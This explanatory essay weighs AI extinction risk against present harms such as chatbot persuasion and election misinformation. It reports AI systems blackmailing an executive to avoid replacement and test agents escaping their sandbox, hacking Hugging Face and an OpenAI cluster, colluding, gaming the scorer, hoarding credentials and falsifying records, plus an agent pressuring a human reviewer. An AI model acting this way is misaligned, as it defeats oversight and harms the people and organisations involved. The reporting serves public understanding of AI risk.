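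Warnings from inside the companies became blunter in 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. But Russell says that existential fears do not concern current systems and that human misuse is the greater risk over the next year or two.

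### What tests and incidents have shown

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) examined evidence for some claims closely related to Carlsmith's premises. It found many cases like the boat race but no public example of an AI system seeking power against its makers' wishes, and described the evidence as concerning but inconclusive.

In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including its own Claude Opus 4, in a fictional company. Each model could read company e-mails revealing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. The scenario was artificial and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real. Claude attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the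 situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. A model's good behaviour in a test may therefore not predict how it behaves elsewhere.

In September 2025 OpenAI and the testing firm Apollo Research reported that further training had cut covert rule-breaking by one OpenAI model from 13% of test runs to 0.4%. However, the retrained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement.

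The most important evidence so far comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of difficult hacking tasks, on computers that should have had no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with software tools, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained a limited amount of private data there and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and nobody had told them to do any of this.

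OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

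The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and some were impossible. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it, although early accounts, including one in Fortune (2026), described them as looking for answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

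Models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, so investigators could see that many agents recognized the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been active on their shared message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company, then carried on when another agent sent it a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that wrote that the hacking was "clearly unethical". About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The cases METR found were small trials, and where the agents gave a reason, they were trying to deceive the scorer, not people.

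This is strong evidence that AI systems can knowingly exceed their instructions and cooperate in doing so. It also supports part of the fourth premise, because OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. That is close to the kind of power-seeking of which the 2023 review found no example.

The incident does not show an ability to end humanity, or even to keep control when people try to take it back. The attack ended after Hugging Face cut off access and many of the agents' runs stopped. The damage was far below $1 trillion. OpenAI had also left out protections that it uses in its products. In later tests, adding the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT made attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. OpenAI's monitoring system, which was not running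 at the time of the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

Those figures are reassuring about the safeguards, but safeguards only help if the company turns them on, and OpenAI was slow to recognize the problem. One OpenAI team had noticed unauthorized messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand their significance. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

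METR's investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI for much of the analysis because there was too much material for them to read themselves. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second question matters most for judging the risk of extinction, and nobody has answered it publicly.

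Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic said in July that three of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The company explained that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had acted without authorization on the live internet in 10 of 122 hacking challenges. One agent invented several identities to pressure a real software reviewer into accepting malicious code, according to the newsletter Live in the Future's *AI Weekly* (2026). That case is more worrying than the attempts to fool a scorer because the agent targeted a person.

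People who study such failures disagree about how unusual they are. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes the July incident as the kind of failure to expect from any complicated system. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was routine but that the models have become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. Both can be right, because a routine mistake becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable.

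Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition". Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on volition in any deep sense, because an agent that pursues a test score through other companies' computers causes the same damage whether or not it has experiences or desires. The 2026 International AI Safety Report finds early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that would allow a loss of control.

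### When the hazard begins

Nuclear weapons could cause a catastrophe today, but permanent loss of control over AI cannot happen until someone builds a sufficiently capable system. The risk by any given date therefore depends on when that system arrives. Suppose the chance of permanent loss of control is 0.5% a year once such a system exists. The chance that it happens by 2050 is then about 10% if the system arrives in 2030 and zero if it arrives in 2050. By 2100 the chances are about 30% and 22%, a smaller difference.

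Treating the hazard as constant is a simplification. Yudkowsky and Soares think most of the danger would come soon after the first superintelligence appeared. The hazard could also be lower if superintelligence arrived later, because researchers would have had more time to learn how to control it.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, gives medians around the end of this decade for an "automated coder", a system so good that an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than give up the AI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, and their median year for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th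 percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047.

Someone could consistently expect an automated coder in 2029 and AGI in 2050, because programming is only one occupation. But the AI Futures Project expects automated programming to speed up AI research, so that systems able to do nearly all other mental work follow fairly soon. A 20-year gap would mean this effect is weak, perhaps because experiments need scarce computing power or because many jobs require knowledge that no one has written down.

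Neither milestone closely tracks the risk of losing control. Axios lists abilities that present systems lack, including planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. An AI system might acquire these before it could do the work of a good lawyer, so the hazard could begin before the panel's AGI arrives. It could also begin later than a milestone suggests, since an AI that programs excellently might still be unable to run a supply chain or deceive a government. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies improved their safeguards. That would be far less severe than extinction, but it would make some form of lost control a near-term hazard by any definition.

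### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative to this view is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may become as important as electricity and that its capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they deny that capability automatically brings power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people gained this ability through tools and institutions, with little change in their brains, and that AI is another such tool. They would concentrate on preventing capable systems from becoming powerful, whereas those who fear superintelligence mostly try to give very powerful systems good aims.

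They think ordinary caution already provides much of this protection. Factory owners took about 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their factories. Hospitals, banks and airlines are slow to trust software where errors have serious consequences. An AI system would have to work reliably in minor roles before anyone gave it important ones, so a robot that robbed a shop when asked to fetch paperclips quickly would never be given more responsibility.

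A deceptive system might pass these early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to monitor it and limit what it can access. People with AI tools should also be able to match an AI system at most tasks that matter. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system's aims diverge disastrously from those of its makers, "speculative", meaning that the true risk could be zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements ruled out an impact.

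They also see a danger in acting on the fear. If governments let only a few approved companies build advanced AI, those companies become more powerful and everyone else has fewer tools for defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* develops this point and favours resilience, which means strengthening society against attacks and failures from any source. For example, better computer security would help against both criminals and runaway AI agents.

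The July incident shows a gap in the argument about trust. Institutions can decide what access to give an AI system, but the agents took access that nobody had given them. They did so inside a laboratory, before any customer had adopted the main model involved, so slow adoption offered no protection. The incident does support Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect, because ordinary monitoring and standard restrictions would probably have prevented most of it.

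People with AI tools can keep up only if those tools are reliable. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack even though some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and the investigators described their AI assistants as often unreliable. AI oversight can still be useful because people can use several models and check samples of their work, but it becomes harder to rely on as the systems being examined become more capable than the people checking them.

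The asteroid comparison is helpful up to a point. Astronomers could safely measure the asteroid's path years before a possible impact. Researchers can study weaker AI systems in a similar way, but to test how a superintelligence behaves when it has a real chance to take control, they may have to give it that chance.

### Nuclear war as the likelier disaster

Axios reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and another pioneer of modern AI, considers AI doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has a good case, because nuclear warheads already exist, whereas an AI catastrophe requires inventions that may not come soon and then a long series of failures to control them. LeCun has also argued for years that the desire to dominate comes from the evolution of social animals, not from intelligence itself, so engineers needn't build it into machines. He expects people to make AI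 safe gradually, as they did with jet engines.

Carlsmith, however, argues that power would be useful to systems with many different aims, whether or not they have an inborn desire to dominate, and some of the July agents collected access for that reason. LeCun's comparison with jet engines is a stronger objection. Engineers will probably fix many failures as they find them, but an early failure might be too large to recover from.

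Even if LeCun is right about the probabilities, nuclear war could still pose a smaller extinction risk than AI. Suppose that a nuclear holocaust has a 10% chance of happening this century and that one in a hundred would kill everyone, which makes the extinction risk 0.1%. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe is only a tenth as likely, at 1%, but that half of such catastrophes would kill everyone. The extinction risk from AI would then be 0.5%, five times the risk from nuclear war.

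### Do the companies benefit from fear?

Another objection is that AI companies benefit from frightening people, because a product that might destroy the world sounds powerful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to go public. A Lawfare article uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to advertise it. On this reading, a report about agents that broke into another company also advertises what the agents can do. The article does not claim that OpenAI arranged the attack for publicity.

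The companies' conduct adds to the suspicion. Anthropic removed a promise to stop developing its models if it could not control their risks, arguing that less careful rivals would otherwise take the lead. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argued that Amodei's policy proposals seemed far too mild for the catastrophe he described. He has since called for the industry to slow down, which partly answers that criticism, though a slowdown might also suit Anthropic because it is already near the front.

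The objection is much weaker against people outside the industry. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, Russell and Bengio are university professors, and Coxon gave up his job. Yudkowsky was making a version of this argument before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Warnings can also hurt a company by inviting regulation. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to the language models his former competitors sell, so he gains if investors believe those models are a dead end.

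Motives are a good reason to check a claim but can't show that it is false. On the other side of the debate, oliviahelens also appeals to motive, suggesting in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular because people want it to be true. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the executives' warnings may be self-serving but still think dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. That is a sensible way to treat the companies, whose forecasts deserve little weight without outside support. Their admissions about their own failures are more credible, particularly when independent investigators have seen the records.

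### What would change minds

Sceptics would have more reason to worry if agents broke into systems under full monitoring, or if they copied themselves or resisted shutdown when no test score was at stake. More break-ins during tests with the safeguards off would add little to what people already know. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to examine after such incidents, including whether the agents would have gone on to more serious harm. A clear finding that they would have done so would greatly strengthen the case for putting loss of control first.

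Narayanan and Kapoor also make two testable predictions. They do not expect AI to do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They discount persuasion experiments in which participants have little at stake, such as those where people give a small bonus to charity. If AI clearly beat teams of good forecasters, or regularly persuaded people to act against their own interests, it would be harder to argue that people with ordinary tools can keep up.

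Evidence could also make worried researchers less concerned. Investigators might trace the July behaviour to particular features of training, and developers might remove it in a way that still worked in much more capable models. Several years in which agents did more work with fewer serious violations would also reassure them, and a long slowdown in AI progress would postpone the hazard.

Good behaviour alone would not persuade Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect a dangerous system to behave well until it is strong enough to win. This is a weakness in their position, since almost any reassuring observation fits it. Their expectation also makes research on identifying a model's aims from its internal workings especially valuable. If researchers could do this reliably, and could show that the method catches models deliberately trained to deceive, both sides would have a test that did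 not depend on the model's behaviour.

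## The case for putting present AI harms first: misinformation

Those who put present harms first, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, start with people AI systems have already harmed, whereas the argument about loss of control is mostly about systems nobody has built. Misinformation is the present harm that has most worried business and political leaders, and researchers have tested AI's power to persuade in some very large experiments. A chatbot can change opinions better than a skilled human can, at least in a written conversation. Researchers have much less evidence about how often chatbots change opinions outside experiments, or what people do afterwards.

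### Harms with known victims

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Elon Musk and many researchers signed it. The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". Within days, Gebru, Bender and two co-authors objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present and follow from the acts of people and corporations", and they wanted regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

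Some tech experts who criticized the letter calling for an AI pause, which had cited their research, agreed with some of its remedies for misinformation. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes them supporting watermarks and other ways to tell real media from synthetic. They thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals.

That June, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023) also treated talk of extinction as a distraction. Besides misinformation, present harms include discrimination by automated systems, surveillance, and fraud, such as the faked video call that led an employee of the engineering firm Arup to pay out about $25 million in 2024. The Oxford researchers Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) add the water and energy that data centres consume.

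One argument for this ranking, made in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), is that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction believed that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. They didn't, which suggests that they thought the danger was further off. That inference is weaker now that one of them, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down.

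Another argument is that people can measure a present harm, try a remedy and see whether it works, which nobody can do with extinction.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, object that *Nature* never considered the consequences of being wrong. Ignoring a justified fear of extinction could be catastrophic, whereas taking a groundless one seriously only wastes some effort. This is a fair criticism of the editorial, but it doesn't show that present harms deserve less attention than they get, which depends on how large those harms are.

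### What the World Economic Forum's survey measures

People often cite the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) as evidence that misinformation is among the world's greatest dangers. Respondents compared 33 global risks over three periods, and the list included "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate entry from misinformation.

| Risk | Likeliest to cause a global crisis in 2026 | Severity over two years | Severity over ten years |
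|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th (7% chose it) | 2nd | 4th |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 8th (4% chose it) | 30th | 5th |

AI ranked 8th for 2026 but only 30th for the next two years, partly because the two questions worked differently. For 2026, each respondent picked a single risk, and the 4% who picked AI were enough to put it 8th. For the longer periods, respondents scored every risk from 1 to 7, and a small worried group barely changes an average. The World Economic Forum also suggests that respondents see AI's harms as distant, or count them under other headings, such as misinformation.

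The survey used 1,302 responses from the World Economic Forum's own network of academics, executives, officials and other leaders. They answered in August and September 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Forum did not ask them to estimate deaths, costs or probabilities, and it says its report "does not offer predictions". The rankings therefore measure respondents' concern rather than actual damage. Only 1% of respondents picked biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards as the most likely cause of a global crisis in 2026. That is a reasonable answer about a single year, but it is weak evidence of which danger could kill the most people.

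Concern about misinformation can prompt further concern. In June 2026 *The Lancet* announced a commission on misinformation and health, in an announcement that opens by citing the rankings of the World Economic Forum and the United Nations. Larson, Dodoo and colleagues (2026), in *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security*, write that misinformation disrupts clinical trials, vaccination and the control of outbreaks, and that AI complicates the problem because it can convincingly imitate real people and events. The commission will study how this happens and how much it affects health. Because it has only just begun, its existence shows that leading health researchers take the problem seriously but does not establish how large the problem is.

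The commission also takes a broad view of misinformation. Wellcome's *Rethinking Misinformation, Health and Human Security* (2026), which describes a grant supporting the commission's work, says that the most damaging stories often work through fear and distrust without stating anything false. If so, fact-checking will miss much of the harm.

### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. A control group had no such chat. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by about 8 points,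 and models told to supply facts and evidence moved it by almost 11. Chats were 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of a chat with GPT-4o remained.

Models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. A model's size mattered less than how developers had trained and instructed it. In one test, a second model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts for every reply. This raised the effect of a model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A propagandist might therefore not need a large AI company's help.

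However, fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. In the most persuasive set-ups almost 30% were inaccurate, but telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to be mainly a by-product of making so many claims. A campaign that used only true statements could probably persuade about as well, so better fact-checking would leave people better informed but would not remove AI's influence over opinion.

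Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of real candidates in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025). Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people chatted with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the health-news site The Doctor Will See You Now, the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier elections. The Trump chatbot moved Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about 10 points, perhaps because voters there had weaker attachments to the candidates. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third of the change remained weeks later.

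Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in a real campaign. They could be larger, because knowing about the attempt should put people on their guard, or smaller, because people in a study agree to read the arguments, which few voters would do for an unwanted message.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the researchers were at Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000. The debaters among them, who included four world champions, also chose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

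| Who tried to persuade | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching on the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Readers were also poor at noticing errors. Their sense that the other side had lied to them was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

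Most of the effect of a single conversation had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. Nobody knows yet whether many conversations with the same chatbot would have a larger lasting effect.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that a chatbot reduced by about 20% people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held, and that the effect lasted at least two months. In 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The net effect on society depends on who runs the chatbots, what those operators want and which sources people would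 otherwise use.

### What people found in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024. Researchers who looked for deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video of events that never happened) found few, although many commentators had expected a great many. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, counted 16 AI fakes that spread widely during the British general election, and 11 during the European and French elections combined. He found no evidence that they had changed a result. The News Literacy Project, an American charity, collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US election, and about 6% involved generative AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around several major elections, though the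 company has an interest in a low figure.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), they report that half had no deceptive purpose. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid arrest. Most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI, by hiring an actor or mislabelling an old video.

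Two cases show how hard it is to judge whether a deepfake has affected an election. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost, and some reports called it the first election swung by a deepfake, but the winning party had led most polls for months. A few days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won with 63% of the vote.

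These counts probably miss a good deal. They cover fakes that spread in public and that someone noticed, and a fake video is much easier to recognize than a paragraph written by a language model. They also leave out private conversations, where AI persuades best. Campaigns have also changed their methods since 2024. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, including a company's case study from a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A company's account of its own success is weak evidence that the method works, but it shows that people are trying it.

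The counts also leave out voters who consult a chatbot themselves. In a survey by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, 13% of eligible British voters had used one for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election. In an accompanying experiment, chatbots improved people's political knowledge about as much as searching the internet did. But the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC reported in 2025 that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, most often with sources. Ordinary errors like these may reach many more people than deliberate fakes do.

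Deepfakes can also do harm without fooling anyone, if politicians use their existence to deny real evidence. Counting the fakes in circulation would miss this harm. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in experiments with some 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video.

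### From opinions to actions

Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their own names and e-mail addresses, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to child poverty. A chat with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

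The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Filling a conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the least effective of eight ways to get a signature. People who already supported the cause accounted for most of the effect on signing, and those who did not accounted for most of the effect on opinion. A political campaign could therefore gain more by using AI to get its supporters to act than by using it to convert opponents, and it would not need falsehoods to do so.

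In the 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The AI increased donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7. When the researchers offered another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations. Narayanan and Kapoor discount this kind of result because £1 is so little to lose. It shows that people act on what an AI tells them when the stakes are low. It could be much harder to get people to vote against a party they have supported for years, or to refuse a vaccine.

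Field evidence on votes comes mainly from persuasion methods older than chatbots, and it gives reasons to doubt that they change many votes. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of advertising and personal contact on how people vote in general elections was zero. Some early contacts did change opinions, but these changes had usually faded by election day, much as they did in the AI experiments. In 2023, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers to the Twitter feeds of people who had seen posts by Russian agents before the 2016 election. One percent of users received 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

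The best evidence that misinformation has a large effect comes from health. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used experiments to measure how much different posts reduced people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, then combined the results with data on how many Americans had seen such posts in early 2021. Posts that fact-checkers had marked as false reduced the intention to vaccinate by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user. Posts that raised doubts without being marked false reduced it by about 2.3 points, 46 times as much, because far more people saw them. One of these unmarked posts was an accurate newspaper report about a doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination.

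Among some 230 million American users, 2.3 percentage points is about 5 million people, if they all did what they told researchers they would do. That is a serious harm during a pandemic, but AI played no part in it. Most of the harm came from material that was not strictly false, which fits what Wellcome and the *Lancet* commission say about misleading stories. The result also shows that a weak message can do more harm than a strong one if enough people see it.

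### Demand, supply and the sceptics

Reach is also central to the best-known sceptical argument. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier considered whether generative AI might make misinformation worse by making it more plentiful, more convincing or better targeted at individuals. They doubted that any of these changes would matter much.

They argued that demand, not supply, limits the amount of misinformation people consume. The internet already contains more falsehoods than anyone could read, and most people get most of their news from well-known outlets. In a 2019 study of Twitter during the 2016 election, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. These users mostly look for material that fits what they already believe. Doubling the supply would give them more to choose from, but it would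 not give other people a reason to start reading misinformation.

The newer persuasion results are weak evidence against this argument because participants were paid to take part. The median conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness for large-scale influence. The better reply is that demand has changed. Few people want to read propaganda, but hundreds of millions talk to chatbots every week for other reasons and sometimes ask about politics. Anyone who could bias a popular chatbot's answers would already have an audience. In Scientific American, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky asks how people could detect a model built to promote an anti-democratic ideology.

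The sceptics' argument about quality has become weaker. Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that propagandists could already write convincing articles and edit photographs, so better text and images would add little. This still looks right for single messages. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that AI messages change attitudes, but human writers can do that too. Conversations are different because propagandists could never afford to have an expert debater answer each voter's doubts, whereas AI can do this cheaply and now argues better than expert debaters.

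Targeting has added little to persuasion, much as the sceptics expected. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, giving a model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. They also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the much larger experiments in *Science*.

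People may also learn to resist persuasion by chatbots. According to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), people are less persuaded by chatbots they believe are politically biased. If voters came to see every chatbot as partisan, chatbots would lose much of their influence, though people might also stop believing accurate answers.

### How large could the effect on an election be?

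A simple formula shows how much depends on reach:

votes changed = voters × share who have the conversation × share of those who switch × share of switches that last

In a hypothetical election with 10 million voters, suppose 3% of people who talk to a persuasive chatbot switch sides, and a third of those switches last until polling day. If every voter talked to one, 100,000 votes would change. If 1% did, 1,000 would. In 2024, 13% of British voters used chatbots for election information. The same share here would mean 13,000 changed votes, provided that all the chatbots pushed the same way. That could decide a close race but not a typical one, and rival campaigns' chatbots would cancel out part of the effect.

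The experiments give reasonable estimates of how strongly a conversation affects opinions and how quickly the effect fades. They provide almost no evidence of how many voters would have such a conversation, and only a rough idea of how many would change their vote. Nothing measured so far suggests that AI misinformation has caused harm on the scale of a global catastrophe, and whether it could contribute to one by slowly weakening institutions is a separate question.

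Field experiments would show more, but they need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d on a vote that splits about evenly, researchers need roughly 4/d² people in each of two groups, or about 4,400 per group for an effect of 3 percentage points. If only 5% of the people a campaign contacts accept the conversation, the average effect across everyone it contacts falls to 0.15 points, and researchers need about 1.8 million people per group. This is one reason to be careful with studies that find no effect, since most are far too small to rule out an effect that could decide a close election.

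Researchers can avoid much of the problem by first recruiting people who are willing to chat, then randomly assigning half to a political conversation and half to a neutral one. About 4,400 willing people in each group would then be enough, which would mean contacting some 180,000 in total if the acceptance rate stayed the same. Many American states publish records of who voted, so a study could measure turnout without relying on self-reports, although how people voted would remain secret. Chatbot companies could also let independent researchers measure how often users ask about elections and which way the answers lean.

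## Do present harms and extinction risk compete for attention, or lead into each other?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the people AI is already harming. Other researchers think the two concerns are connected, because present harms could leave societies too weak to withstand a disaster. There is good evidence that talk of extinction does not make the public care less about present harms, but very little evidence about its effect on legislators, funders or newspapers. There is some evidence for the early steps from present harms to an existential catastrophe, but none for the final steps.

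### The distraction argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and colleagues rebuild the critics' case from newspaper articles and interviews. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
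2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from those harms.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than fear of extinction does. AI executives have great influence over policy, as executives do in many industries, but tobacco and energy executives used theirs to play down dangers. AI companies also react to present harms that damage their reputation. In February 2024, for example, Google withdrew an image generator that had produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

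On legislation, the paper cites California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. It also cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. Some of this is now out of date, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and Newsom signed a new law on catastrophic risks that September. Two weeks later Newsom signed another law, on companion chatbots, so the catastrophic-risk law did not stop California from acting on present harms. Still, a few laws in one state are weak evidence about legislators in general.

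The second premise assumes that attention is limited, so that one concern can grow only if the other shrinks. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about extinction can also make people more interested in AI's other risks. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to prevent a loss of control. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the group is not entirely neutral.

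### What headlines about extinction do to public concern

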